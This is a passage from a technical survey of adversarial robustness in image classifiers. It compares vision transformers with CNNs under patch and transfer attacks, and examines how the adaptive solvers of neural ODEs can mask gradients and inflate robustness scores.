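| DeiT-S, light recipe | ViT | 22 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.90 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
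| WideResNet-50-2 | CNN | 68 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 38.14 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Swin-B | ViT | 88 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 38.61 | Mo and colleagues |
| XCiT-S12 | ViT with convolutions | 26 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 41.78 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 29 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 44.44 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| XCiT-L12 | ViT with convolutions | 104 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 47.60 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
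| ViT-B, with warm-ups | ViT | 86 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet pretraining | 8/255 | 50.03 | Mo and colleagues |
| XCiT-S12 | ViT with convolutions | 26 | CIFAR-10, ImageNet pretraining | 8/255 | 56.14 | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CNN | 267 | CIFAR-10, 50 million generated | 8/255 | 70.69 | Wu and colleagues |
| ViT-B/2, 2,000 epochs | ViT | 85 | CIFAR-10, 50 million generated | 8/255 | 71.31 | Wu and colleagues |
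| ViT-L/2, 10,000 epochs | ViT | 302 | CIFAR-10, 50 million generated | 8/255 | 74.97 | Wu and colleagues |

XCiT-L12 has the highest ImageNet score in the table and led RobustBench on ImageNet when Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2022. But it is more than three times the size of ConvNeXt-T, and they didn't train a ConvNeXt of comparable size. According to Wu and colleagues, transformers still led RobustBench on ImageNet in 2024, while WideResNets held the top places on CIFAR-10.

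In July 2024, a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues took first place on CIFAR-10 with 73.71%. It trained for 10,000 epochs, as long as ViT-L/2, on 300 million generated images of higher quality. ViT-L/2 still scored 1.26 points more with fewer parameters, which is the best evidence so far that a ViT can beat a WideResNet at this scale. However, the comparison covers only one training run of each model, and the two runs used different data and optimisers. Wu and colleagues also used only AutoAttack for the final scores.

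Few groups could repeat this training. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-L/2 on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips, which processed 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second. If an epoch means 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 10,000 epochs took about 43 hours on the whole cluster.

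## Patch attacks and transfer between architectures

Most of the attacks described so far change the whole image slightly. A patch attack instead overwrites one small region, usually a square of 16 × 16 pixels, which covers 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image. The attacker can set the patch's 768 colour values freely, whereas a whole-image attack at 4/255 changes 150,528 values by up to 4 levels each. The patch is easy to see, but the threat model represents someone who sticks a printed pattern on an object or wears it, and who doesn't need to hide it.

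In a ViT, a whole-image attack changes every token slightly, while a 16 × 16 patch aligned with the model's grid completely replaces the content of one token and leaves the other 195 image patches untouched.

### Texture patches and data augmentation

Bai and colleagues attacked their ordinarily trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with the Texture Patch Attack, which pastes patches from a fixed collection of textures and optimises their pattern. They allowed four patches covering at most 10% of the image. Under attack, DeiT-S classified 47.7% of images correctly and ResNet-50 19.7%, although the two models were almost equally accurate on clean images.

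They suspected that the strong data augmentation in DeiT-S's training was responsible, so they retrained ResNet-50 with different combinations of the same augmentations. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Augmentation | Clean | Texture patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
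| ResNet-50 | CutMix and RandAugment | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | all three | 76.4 | 48.6 |
| DeiT-S | all three | 76.8 | 47.7 |

With all three augmentations, the two architectures are within a point of each other. CutMix alone accounts for most of the improvement, probably because its pasted rectangles teach the network to classify images that contain a foreign patch. The best ResNet-50 also beat DeiT-S by 34.5% to 28.9% when the attack used ten patches.

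So the 28-point gap came from the training, not self-attention. Bai and colleagues report no texture-patch result for a DeiT-S trained without these augmentations, so the experiment doesn't show how much a ViT's resistance to such patches depends on the augmentations. The Texture Patch Attack is also fairly weak. Attacks that use the model's gradients to optimise every pixel of a patch do far more damage with a twentieth of the area.

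### How one token can capture the attention

A patch attacker can exploit self-attention because, from the first layer onward, it lets every token in a ViT draw on the altered token, whereas a patch affects only nearby features in a CNN's early layers.

Suppose a ViT has 197 tokens, 196 for image patches and one for the final classification. If one token's query matches all 197 keys equally well, with a score of 0, the softmax gives each key a weight of 1/197, or 0.5%. Now the attacker changes one patch so that its key scores $s$ while the others stay at 0. Its weight becomes

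$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + 196}.$$

A score of 2 gives a weight of 3.6%, a score of 5 gives 43%, and a score of 10 gives 99%. At a score of 10, the token's output is almost entirely the attacker's value vector, and the other 196 tokens together contribute less than 1%.

Changing one key can affect many queries at once, because the model compares them all with that key. The score is $q \cdot k/\sqrt{d}$, so if the queries point in roughly the same direction, moving the key in that direction raises its score with all of them. For example, if $d = 64$ and the mean query vector has length 16, moving the key by 5 along that vector raises the average score by 16 × 5/8 = 10.

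Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, studied when an attacker can easily draw attention to a single token. They generated random tokens and measured how far one had to move before at least 95% of the queries gave it at least 99% of their attention. The necessary change was smaller when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the vectors were longer, and when the average token was further from zero. The last condition separates queries and keys into two distant clusters, so a key that moves towards the queries easily draws more attention than all the others.

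Trained ViTs seem to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest singular value of $W_Q W_K^\top$, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector, was 61 after training and 0.8 before. In DeiT-B it was 175.

According to *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), ViTs cope better than CNNs with naturally corrupted patches because attention largely ignores them, but an adversary can draw attention to a patch. As a defence, the paper proposes temperature scaling, which divides the attention scores by a constant to flatten the weights. In the example above, dividing by 2 would lower the weight from 99% to 43%. This makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because an attacker who knows the constant can try for a higher score.

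### Attacks aimed at attention

Standard PGD makes poor use of this weakness. In the softmax example, the slope of the weight with respect to its score is $w(1 - w)$, which is only 0.005 at the start but reaches 0.25 when the weight is 50%. Raising the score gains the attack little at first, so it mostly changes the value vector instead. Lovisotto and colleagues found that in trained ViTs, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values.

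Attention-Fool, an attack by Lovisotto and colleagues, adds the attention scores from before the softmax to the loss, because the softmax can shrink their gradient. It combines all heads and layers using a smooth maximum, which favours capturing a few heads completely over shifting all of them slightly. One version targets only the query of the classification token. They placed a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images and ran 250 steps of PGD, with and without momentum (averaging the gradient over successive steps). The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the last column uses the version for the classification token.

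| Model | Clean | PGD | PGD with momentum | With momentum and attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |

The ViTs do much worse than ResNet-50, even under plain PGD. However, placing the patch in the corner may favour the CNN, and Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a patch in the centre could hurt it more. On the DeiT models, momentum helped the attack more than the attention loss did.

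Croce and Hein later reduced DeiT-B's accuracy from 13.1% to 0% with a patch in the same corner, using APGD with the margin loss and no attention term. ViTs are therefore vulnerable to patches, but a strong enough general attack can exploit this weakness without a special loss.

The attention loss made a larger difference to DETR, an object detector that passes the output of a CNN to a transformer. A patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered the average precision of one DETR model from 54.4 to 31.8 when trained with the standard loss, and to 2.1 when trained with the attention loss as well. Lovisotto and colleagues ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch was suppressing the detection of objects elsewhere in the image.

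Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, also chose where to put the patch. For a ViT, their attack selects the image patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, then raises both the classification loss and the attention paid to that patch. On DeiT-B, accuracy under attack was 22.1% with the classification loss alone, 63.5% when they added the attention loss, and 19.0% when they also corrected for conflicts between the gradients of the two losses. For a CNN, they chose the patch where the loss had the largest average gradient.

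An attack using one patch and only the classification loss reduced accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. The larger models were nearly equal, at 22.1% for DeiT-B and 22.6% for ResNet-152. With four patches, every model's accuracy was below 1.5%.

Fu and colleagues then limited the number of pixels the attacker could change, or the size of the change, and the ranking reversed:

| Allowed change | DeiT-S (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
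|---|---|---|
| About 50 pixels in one patch | 59.7 | 49.0 |
| About 200 pixels in one patch | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| About 200 pixels anywhere | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| One whole patch, by up to 8 levels | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| One whole patch, by up to 128 levels | 14.5 | 24.6 |

DeiT-S does worse than ResNet-50 only when the attacker changes many pixels of the same patch by a large amount. This fits the softmax example, where a small rise in the score barely changes the attention weight, but a large rise makes that weight dominate the others.

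Some of these searches were far from optimal, though. When Fu and colleagues allowed changes to about 25 pixels, ResNet-50's accuracy was 38.5% if the pixels had to lie within 32 patches and 49.2% if they could lie anywhere. An optimal unrestricted search would reduce accuracy at least as much as the restricted one, because it could choose the same pixels.

### The position of the patch

Patch position matters more for CNNs than for ViTs. In tests by Fu and colleagues, choosing the patch at random instead of by the best method raised accuracy under attack by about 1 point for DeiT-S and almost 8 points for ResNet-50. An attack that chooses patch positions poorly will therefore make the CNN look more robust than the ViT.

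Croce and Hein searched much more thoroughly. They tried all 196 positions where a patch covers exactly one token, and 169 where it covers a quarter of each of four tokens. They ran 20 steps of APGD at every position, kept the 20% with the highest loss, and ran another 480 steps on those. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50. The ResNet's apparent advantage came mostly from the weaker attack used by Fu and colleagues, since the difference in test images can't explain a fall from 24.0% to 1.2%.

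Croce and Hein conclude that patch attacks on models that divide the image into tokens work better when the patch straddles several tokens than when it covers one, but they have little evidence for this. Among the ordinarily trained models, straddling helped the attack only on XCiT-S, where accuracy was 6.7% with aligned patches and 4.9% with straddling ones, a difference of 18 images in 1,000. DeiT-S classified no images correctly with either placement, and aligned patches raised its loss more on average.

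In models adversarially trained against small whole-image changes, straddling patches lowered the figure for DeiT-S from 24.7% to 22.5% and raised the figure for ResNet-50 from 15.3% to 17.4%. A ResNet has no token grid, so differences of this size may have nothing to do with tokens.

This training also made all the models more robust to patches. When the attacker could choose between aligned and straddling positions, ConvNeXt-T scored 21.9%, DeiT-S 21.4%, XCiT-S12 18.7% and ResNet-50 between 14.5% and 16.3%, depending on the training run. ConvNeXt-T, a modern CNN, and DeiT-S, a plain ViT, were about equally robust, and both did better than the older ResNet-50.

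### Large patches and certified defences

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested patches meant to look realistic on clothing. They fine-tuned four ViTs to decide whether an image shows a person, and trained patches to hide the person. During training, they rotated and resized the patches, varied the lighting, and added fabric-like creases. The patches succeeded on 40.0% of images against a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, on 66.4% against a version pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and on 65.2% and 99.97% against two models from the self-supervised DINO family.

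Cools and colleagues take this as confirmation that patch attacks designed for CNNs carry over to ViTs. But they appear to have optimised each patch on a ViT, so only the method of making the patches carried over. They also resized the patches to 30–60% of the image, at least 60 times the area of a 16 × 16 patch. A patch that large can cover the person, and they didn't compare it with a random pattern of the same size. They tested no CNN classifier and no printed patches, so the study gives little evidence of which architecture is safer.

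Certified defences can rule out successful attacks by patches up to a given size, and a ViT's tokens reduce the computation some of these defences need. One approach classifies the image many times, each time from a narrow vertical strip, and takes a vote. A patch can change only the votes of strips it touches. Suppose the strips are 19 pixels wide and start at each of 224 columns, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 16 pixels wide touches at most 16 + 19 − 1 = 34 strips. Moving one vote from the leading class to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so a lead of more than 68 votes guarantees that no such patch can change the result.

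A CNN normally has to process the blank area around each strip, but a ViT can drop the tokens that cover only that area. A 19-pixel strip touches at most three of the 14 columns of tokens, so at most 42 of the 196 image tokens remain. However, the model has to recognise objects from strips showing less than a tenth of the image.

### Transfer between ViTs and CNNs

A patch attacker with the model's gradients can defeat either architecture, but an attacker without them may have to rely on a transfer attack. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) measured how often transfer attacks succeed between ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT). BiT models are CNNs pretrained on very large datasets, as ViTs usually are.

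The transfer test for each pair of models used 1,000 images that both classified correctly. Attacks were computed on one model and then tested on the other. The results are for the most successful of three whole-image attacks. On ImageNet, the attack radius was 0.062 (about 16/255). At that radius, APGD fooled every model on every image when computed on the model itself. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images on which the transferred attack succeeded.

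| Attack computed on | ViT-L/16 | BiT, ResNet-50 size | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1 | 40.8 | 44.0 |
| BiT, ResNet-50 size | 8.4 | – | 24.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8 | 55.3 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 89.4 |

Attacks transferred well between similar ViTs and between similar ResNets, but much less well from one family to another. They transferred better from ViTs to CNNs than from CNNs to ViTs. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found the same asymmetry between ViT-B/16 and the CNN Inception-v3.

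The difference between attention and convolution can't fully explain the low transfer rates. BiT and ResNet-50 are both CNNs, yet attacks on BiT fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time. Attacks on the 512-pixel version of ViT-L/16 fooled the 224-pixel version only 43.4% of the time.

Training history may also affect transfer. On CIFAR-10, attacks generated against ViT-B/16 fooled the BiT model 43.4% of the time and a small ResNet 13.9% of the time. Both targets are CNNs, but only BiT shares the ViT's large-scale pretraining. The two CNNs also differ in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

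### An ensemble of a ViT and a CNN

If few attacks transfer between ViTs and CNNs, combining the two might be a defence. Mahmood and colleagues tested an ensemble that picks one of its two models at random for each image. For ImageNet, the models were the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 and a large BiT model. An attack computed on the ViT alone fools the ViT every time and the BiT model 26.3% of the time. Against the ensemble, it therefore succeeds on about 63% of images on average, which seems to leave 37% robust accuracy.

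But an attacker who knows both models can attack them together. Mahmood and colleagues did this with the self-attention blended gradient attack (SAGA), which follows the sign of

$$G = \alpha_C \nabla_x L_C + \alpha_V\, \phi \odot \nabla_x L_V.$$

Here $L_C$ and $L_V$ are the losses of the CNN and the ViT, and the weights $\alpha_C$ and $\alpha_V$ keep one gradient from dominating the other. To compute the map $\phi$, the attack multiplies the ViT's attention matrices across its layers to estimate which parts of the image influence the output, then multiplies the result by the image. The symbol $\odot$ denotes value-by-value multiplication, which concentrates the attack on the parts of the image that the ViT uses.

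SAGA succeeded on 91.8% of ImageNet images, 84.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images. This left the ensemble with robust accuracy of only 8.2% on ImageNet and 26% on CIFAR-10, and a stronger joint attack might lower the CIFAR-10 figure further. SAGA beat a simple sum of the two gradients on all three datasets, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the attention map.

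The ensemble did much better against black-box attacks. Against RayS, which uses only the predicted labels and was allowed 10,000 queries per image, the ensemble raised robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points on ImageNet. In a second test on CIFAR-10, the attacker had all the training data, trained a substitute ViT on the ensemble's outputs, and used the substitute to craft adversarial examples. The ensemble's accuracy on these was 57%, 26.2 points higher than a single model's.

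Low transfer may not be the only reason for these gains, because the ensemble also picks a model at random, which by itself hampers query-based attacks. An attacker could repeat each query to see how both models respond, and could also train two substitutes, a ViT and a CNN, and run SAGA on the pair. Mahmood and colleagues tried CNN substitutes and found them less effective, but their main results use only the single ViT.

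### Newer transfer attacks

Transfer rates depend heavily on the attack. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used many attacks to create adversarial images on ResNet-50, with a radius of 16/255 and ten steps, then tested the images on other ordinarily trained models. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of these attacks. I-FGSM is essentially PGD without a random start, MI-FGSM adds momentum, VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from nearby points, and GRA is a stronger gradient-based attack.

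| Attack | VGG-16 (CNN) | Inception-v3 (CNN) | ViT | PiT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 47.0 | 53.5 |
| GRA | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 61.9 | 70.9 |

The plain ViT is still the hardest target, but the attack success rate against it rises from 7.5% to 46.3% without the attacker knowing its architecture or weights. Under I-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, the success rate against Swin is within four percentage points of the rate against Inception-v3, and GRA fools Swin on 70.9% of images, so low transfer isn't a property of transformers in general.

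*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports that early attempts to apply CNN transfer methods with a ViT as the source model worked poorly, which led researchers to design attacks around the ViT's components. One of these, PNA, ignores the gradient through the attention weights, the opposite of what Attention-Fool does. Attention-Fool exploits one known model, while a transfer attack has to avoid depending on details of its source model. Token gradient regularization (TGR) suppresses extreme gradients for the same reason, and GNS-HFA rescales gradients and adds noise at high frequencies. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) computes its perturbation on four transformers at once.

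*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods at a radius of 8/255, half that used by Wang and colleagues. Attacks crafted on Visformer-S, a transformer with some convolutions, transferred better to the CNN ResNet-101 than to another transformer, ViT-B/16. A basic momentum attack succeeded on 25.0% of images against ResNet-101 and 18.5% against ViT-B/16. The rates were 50.4% and 30.3% for TGR, and 68.4% and 49.1% for GNS-HFA. Gao and colleagues' own method, which concentrates on middle and low frequencies, improved on GNS-HFA by an average of 7.2% against ViTs and 2.3% against CNNs.

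Attacks still transfer well between ViTs. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that black-box attacks succeeded 84.5% to 100% of the time on ViTs, compared with 52.8% to 95.4% on CNNs. This is weak evidence that CNNs are safer, because a good white-box attack on an undefended network should succeed close to 100% of the time, and the one on CNNs succeeded only 79.6% of the time on the dataset with the lowest CNN figures.

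The low transfer that Mahmood and colleagues found therefore still holds for simple attacks computed on a CNN and used on a plain ViT. Newer attacks, and attacks computed on a transformer, transfer much better. Their black-box results for the ensemble predate most of these methods, so they probably overstate how well the ensemble would resist a well-equipped attacker today.

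## Neural ODEs and the solver that hides the gradient

In 2019, two research groups reported that neural ODEs resist adversarial examples better than CNNs, even without adversarial training. In 2020, a third group built a neural ODE that seemed to beat adversarially trained networks, then reduced its accuracy to zero by changing the attack. The group attributed the misleading scores to the numerical solver.

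### From residual blocks to adaptive steps

The simplest solver is Euler's method. It computes the slope $f$ at the current point, follows that slope in a straight line for a step of length $h$, and repeats:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + h\,f(z_k, t_k).$$

With $h = 1$, this is the formula for a residual block, except that the blocks of a residual network normally have different weights.

Shorter steps make the solution more accurate. For $dz/dt = -z$ with $z(0) = 1$, the exact value at $t = 1$ is 0.368. A single Euler step gives 0, and ten steps of 0.1 give 0.349. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4) combines four slopes per step and gives 0.375 in a single step.

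Euler and RK4 normally use a step length chosen in advance. The most common adaptive-step solver in this literature is DOPRI5, the Dormand–Prince method, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*. At each step, DOPRI5 computes a fourth-order solution $\hat{y}$ and a more accurate fifth-order solution $y$, and uses their difference to estimate the error:

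$$\mathrm{err} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{s_i}\right)^2}, \qquad s_i = \tau + \tau\max\big(|y_i^{\text{old}}|, |y_i|\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of values in the state, $y^{\text{old}}$ is the state before the step, and $\tau$ is the tolerance, which the user sets. If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step and moves on. Otherwise it rejects the step and tries again from the same point. In both cases, the next step length is

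$$h_{\text{new}} = h \cdot \min\big(10,\ \max(0.2,\ 0.9\,\mathrm{err}^{-1/5})\big).$$

The fifth root appears because the error of a fourth-order step scales with the fifth power of its length. The factor 0.9 is a typical safety margin, and the limits 10 and 0.2 prevent sudden changes in step size.

Suppose the state is a single number of size 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, so $s = 0.2$. The current step is also 0.2. If the two solutions differ by 0.1, err is 0.5, so the solver accepts the step and multiplies its length by $0.9 \times 2^{1/5} \approx 1.03$, which makes the next step 0.207. If they differ by 0.4, err is 2, so the solver rejects the step, multiplies its length by $0.9 \times 0.5^{1/5} \approx 0.78$ and tries again with 0.157.

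The step lengths therefore depend on the image. An attacker who changes the image slightly also changes the steps, and may cause the solver to reject a step it would otherwise have accepted.

### The first claims of natural robustness

Yan and colleagues compared small CNNs with neural ODEs of the same size on MNIST, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on ImgNet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 128 × 128-pixel images. After training on clean images only, the neural ODE kept 30.9% accuracy on SVHN against the one-step fast gradient sign method at 8/255, while the CNN kept 5.4%.

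They tested models against PGD that had also been trained on images with random noise. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training runs. TisODE is their modified neural ODE.

| Dataset | PGD radius | CNN | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 32.9 | 64.7 | 67.4 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| SVHN | 3/255 | 32.4 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| SVHN | 5/255 | 14.0 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
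| ImgNet10 | 3/255 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 31.1 |
| ImgNet10 | 5/255 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 14.5 |

The neural ODE did much better than the CNN on digits, but its lead on ImgNet10 was only about one point. The standard deviations on ImgNet10 were between 0.4 and 1.5 points, so that lead could be due to chance.

These neural ODEs used fixed Euler steps, so adaptive steps can't explain their scores. A further test on MNIST suggests that much of the advantage came from applying the same weights many times. Yan and colleagues compared a neural ODE solved in 20 Euler steps with a residual network that repeats one block 20 times. Under the one-step attack at a radius of 0.3, the neural ODE scored 53.4% and the residual network 49.7%. That gap of about 4 points compares with 18 points in the main comparison, where the scores were 42.1% and 24.0%.

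The two networks in this test are almost the same, except that each Euler step adds $0.05f$ to the state, while each residual block adds all of $f$, and the neural ODE also receives the time $t$ as an input. Whatever caused the remaining gap, neither network was very robust. Under PGD at a radius of 0.2, the neural ODE scored 11.8% and the residual network 4.8%.

In *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2019) compared a residual network with two networks containing an ODE, which they solved with DOPRI5. The mixed model has the ODE after two residual blocks, and the "ODE-only" network has it after a single convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, the ODE-only network had 1.20 million parameters and the residual network had 7.92 million.

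The ODE networks were trained with a solver tolerance of 0.001, which was then varied at test time without changing the weights. The table shows clean error and the success rate of ten-step PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit on CIFAR-10, both in per cent. The success rate is calculated only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Model | Tolerance | Clean error | Attack success, ε = 0.01 | Attack success, ε = 0.03 |
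|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | – | 7.3 | 81 | 100 |
| ODE-only | 0.0001 | 9.1 | 73 | 100 |
| ODE-only | 0.001 | 9.2 | 68 | 100 |
| ODE-only | 0.01 | 9.3 | 50 | 98 |
| ODE-only | 0.1 | 10.6 | 35 | 89 |
| ODE-only | 1 | 11.3 | 28 | 81 |

At a radius of 0.03, just below the usual 8/255, PGD fooled the residual network on every image, and it did the same to the ODE-only network at the tolerance used in training. Even at 0.01, the mixed model was barely more robust than the residual network, with an attack success rate of 79% at the training tolerance.

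Loosening the solver's tolerance made the attack less successful, and Carrara and colleagues suggest that a coarser solution dampens the perturbation. As evidence, they found that the distance between the hidden states of clean and attacked images grew less at looser tolerances. But they computed each attack at the tolerance under test. If a loose tolerance gives PGD a worse gradient, the resulting perturbation would also have less effect on the hidden state, so this measurement can't separate the two explanations.

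### Why trajectories that never cross can still move apart

Yan and colleagues use a theorem about differential equations to explain the robustness they found. If $f$ is continuous in time and its Lipschitz constant in $z$ is finite, two solutions that start at different points never meet. When the state is a single number, a trajectory that starts between two others can't cross either one, so it stays between them. A slightly perturbed image that starts between the same two trajectories must also finish between them. Yan and colleagues argue that this limits the effect of a perturbation, and that a CNN has no such limit.

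However, the two outer trajectories can move far apart. Under $dz/dt = 5z$, two states that start 0.01 apart are 1.48 apart at $t = 1$, and they never cross. What limits the growth is Grönwall's inequality, which Yan and colleagues also cite:

$$\|z_1(T) - z_2(T)\| \le e^{CT}\,\|z_1(0) - z_2(0)\|,$$

where $C$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. With $C = 5$ and $T = 1$, the equation could enlarge a perturbation 148 times.

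A residual network has a similar bound. If every block's $f$ has Lipschitz constant $C$, then $K$ blocks can enlarge a difference by at most $(1 + C)^K$. With ten Euler steps of 0.1, each step scales $f$ by 0.1, so for $C = 5$ the factor is $(1 + 0.1 \times 5)^{10} \approx 58$. Neither bound is small enough to guarantee robustness.

The argument also requires a one-dimensional state. In two or more dimensions, a trajectory can go around its neighbours without touching them, and the hidden state of an image classifier has thousands of dimensions.

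The theorem also does not cover the computed solution. Under $dz/dt = -15z$, an Euler step of 0.1 multiplies the state by −0.5. States of 0.1 and 0.2 become −0.05 and −0.1, so their order reverses, which cannot happen with the exact solutions.

### TisODE

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the Lipschitz constant of $f$ is hard to control directly. Their time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE) tries to keep neighbouring trajectories together in another way. It first removes the time input, so that the slope depends only on the state. If a second trajectory starts at a point that the first one reaches at time $T'$, it then follows the same path, only $T'$ ahead. At time $T$, the two outputs differ by

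$$\tilde{z}(T) - z(T) = \int_T^{T+T'} f(z(t))\,dt.$$

This difference is small if the state hardly moves after time $T$. Training therefore adds a penalty on movement between $T$ and $2T$:

$$L_{\text{ss}} = \sum_i \left\| \int_T^{2T} |f(z_i(t))|\,dt \right\|,$$

where $i$ runs over the training images. The bars inside the integral mean the absolute value of each entry.

The derivation covers only perturbed states that lie on the original trajectory, which is a single curve. An attacker can push the state off that curve in thousands of directions. The PGD table accordingly shows small gains, between 0.2 and 2.7 points over the plain neural ODE.

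After adversarial training with the one-step attack on MNIST, TisODE scored 78.9% under PGD at a radius of 0.3, compared with 12.3% for the plain neural ODE and 5.3% for the CNN. All three scored at least 98% under the one-step attack, so the training protected the CNN and the plain neural ODE against little beyond that attack. TisODE's PGD score may reflect real robustness, but it comes from only one iterative attack.

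On SVHN, TisODE with random resizing and padding of the image reached 71.0% accuracy under PGD at 5/255. The same addition also raised the CNN's accuracy from 14.0% to 64.5%. Athalye and colleagues had already broken this randomisation on ImageNet, so neither score is good evidence of robustness.

Yan (2022) repeated the claim of superior robustness in a doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*. The thesis lists AutoAttack results for a defence that rescales CNN feature maps, but not for neural ODEs.

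### A stabilised network that failed under other attacks

Huang and colleagues wanted a network that would be robust after ordinary training because its equation is stable. Their block has two parts, $x$ and $z$, that drive each other:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^\top z - \gamma x), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(W x - \gamma z),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\gamma$ a small damping factor. Without $\sigma$ and $\gamma$, the equations rotate the combined vector $(x, z)$, which changes neither its length nor its distance from other vectors. A perturbation would therefore leave the block exactly as large as it entered.

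Huang and colleagues state a Lyapunov stability theorem for the full equations, meaning that a sufficiently small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, however long the equations run. The theorem doesn't include a bound on how small the change has to be, so it doesn't guarantee anything at 8/255. It also requires $\gamma$ to be positive, and they set it to 0 by default in their experiments.

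The proof has a gap. It shows that at every state, all eigenvalues of the matrix describing how small differences change have negative real parts. Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contractivity of Neural ODEs* that this is not enough when the matrix changes over time, as it does along a trajectory.

Huang and colleagues built two networks from this block. SONet uses it throughout a ten-layer residual network, while SOBlock uses it only in place of the first convolutional layer. They trained both on clean CIFAR-10 images and compared them with ten-layer residual networks trained with TRADES. All attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031, about 8/255. The table gives percentage accuracies for the wider, 64-channel versions.

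| Model | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet, TRADES, weight 1 | 82.74 | 37.64 | 35.78 | 35.78 | 69.97 |
| ResNet, TRADES, weight 6 | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

Under 20-step PGD, SOBlock seemed to beat the best adversarially trained network by 17 points, and its clean accuracy was 15 points higher. Increasing the number of steps to 1,000 lowered its accuracy under attack by only another 7 points, so a convergence check would not have raised much suspicion. Yet the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss, fooled it on every image.

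The SPSA results are another clear sign of masked gradients. SPSA was much weaker than PGD on the adversarially trained ResNets, as it should be, but much stronger than PGD on SOBlock, even though it ran for only 20 steps.

SOBlock's high PGD score was odd because only its first layer has the stable design. That layer preserves distances, so it passes the perturbation at full size to an ordinary, undefended residual network. If stability caused the robustness, SONet should have done better than SOBlock.

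### What the solver comparison shows

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained SOBlock and a plain neural ODE with different solvers. For this comparison, SOBlock's remaining layers came from a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10. The Euler and RK4 solvers took fixed steps of length 1. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Solver | SOBlock: clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Plain neural ODE: clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
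|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 94.41 | 0 | 0 | 87.04 | 0 | 0 |
| RK4 | 92.06 | 0 | 0 | 87.78 | 0 | 0 |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 | 87.41 | 42.69 | 13.14 |
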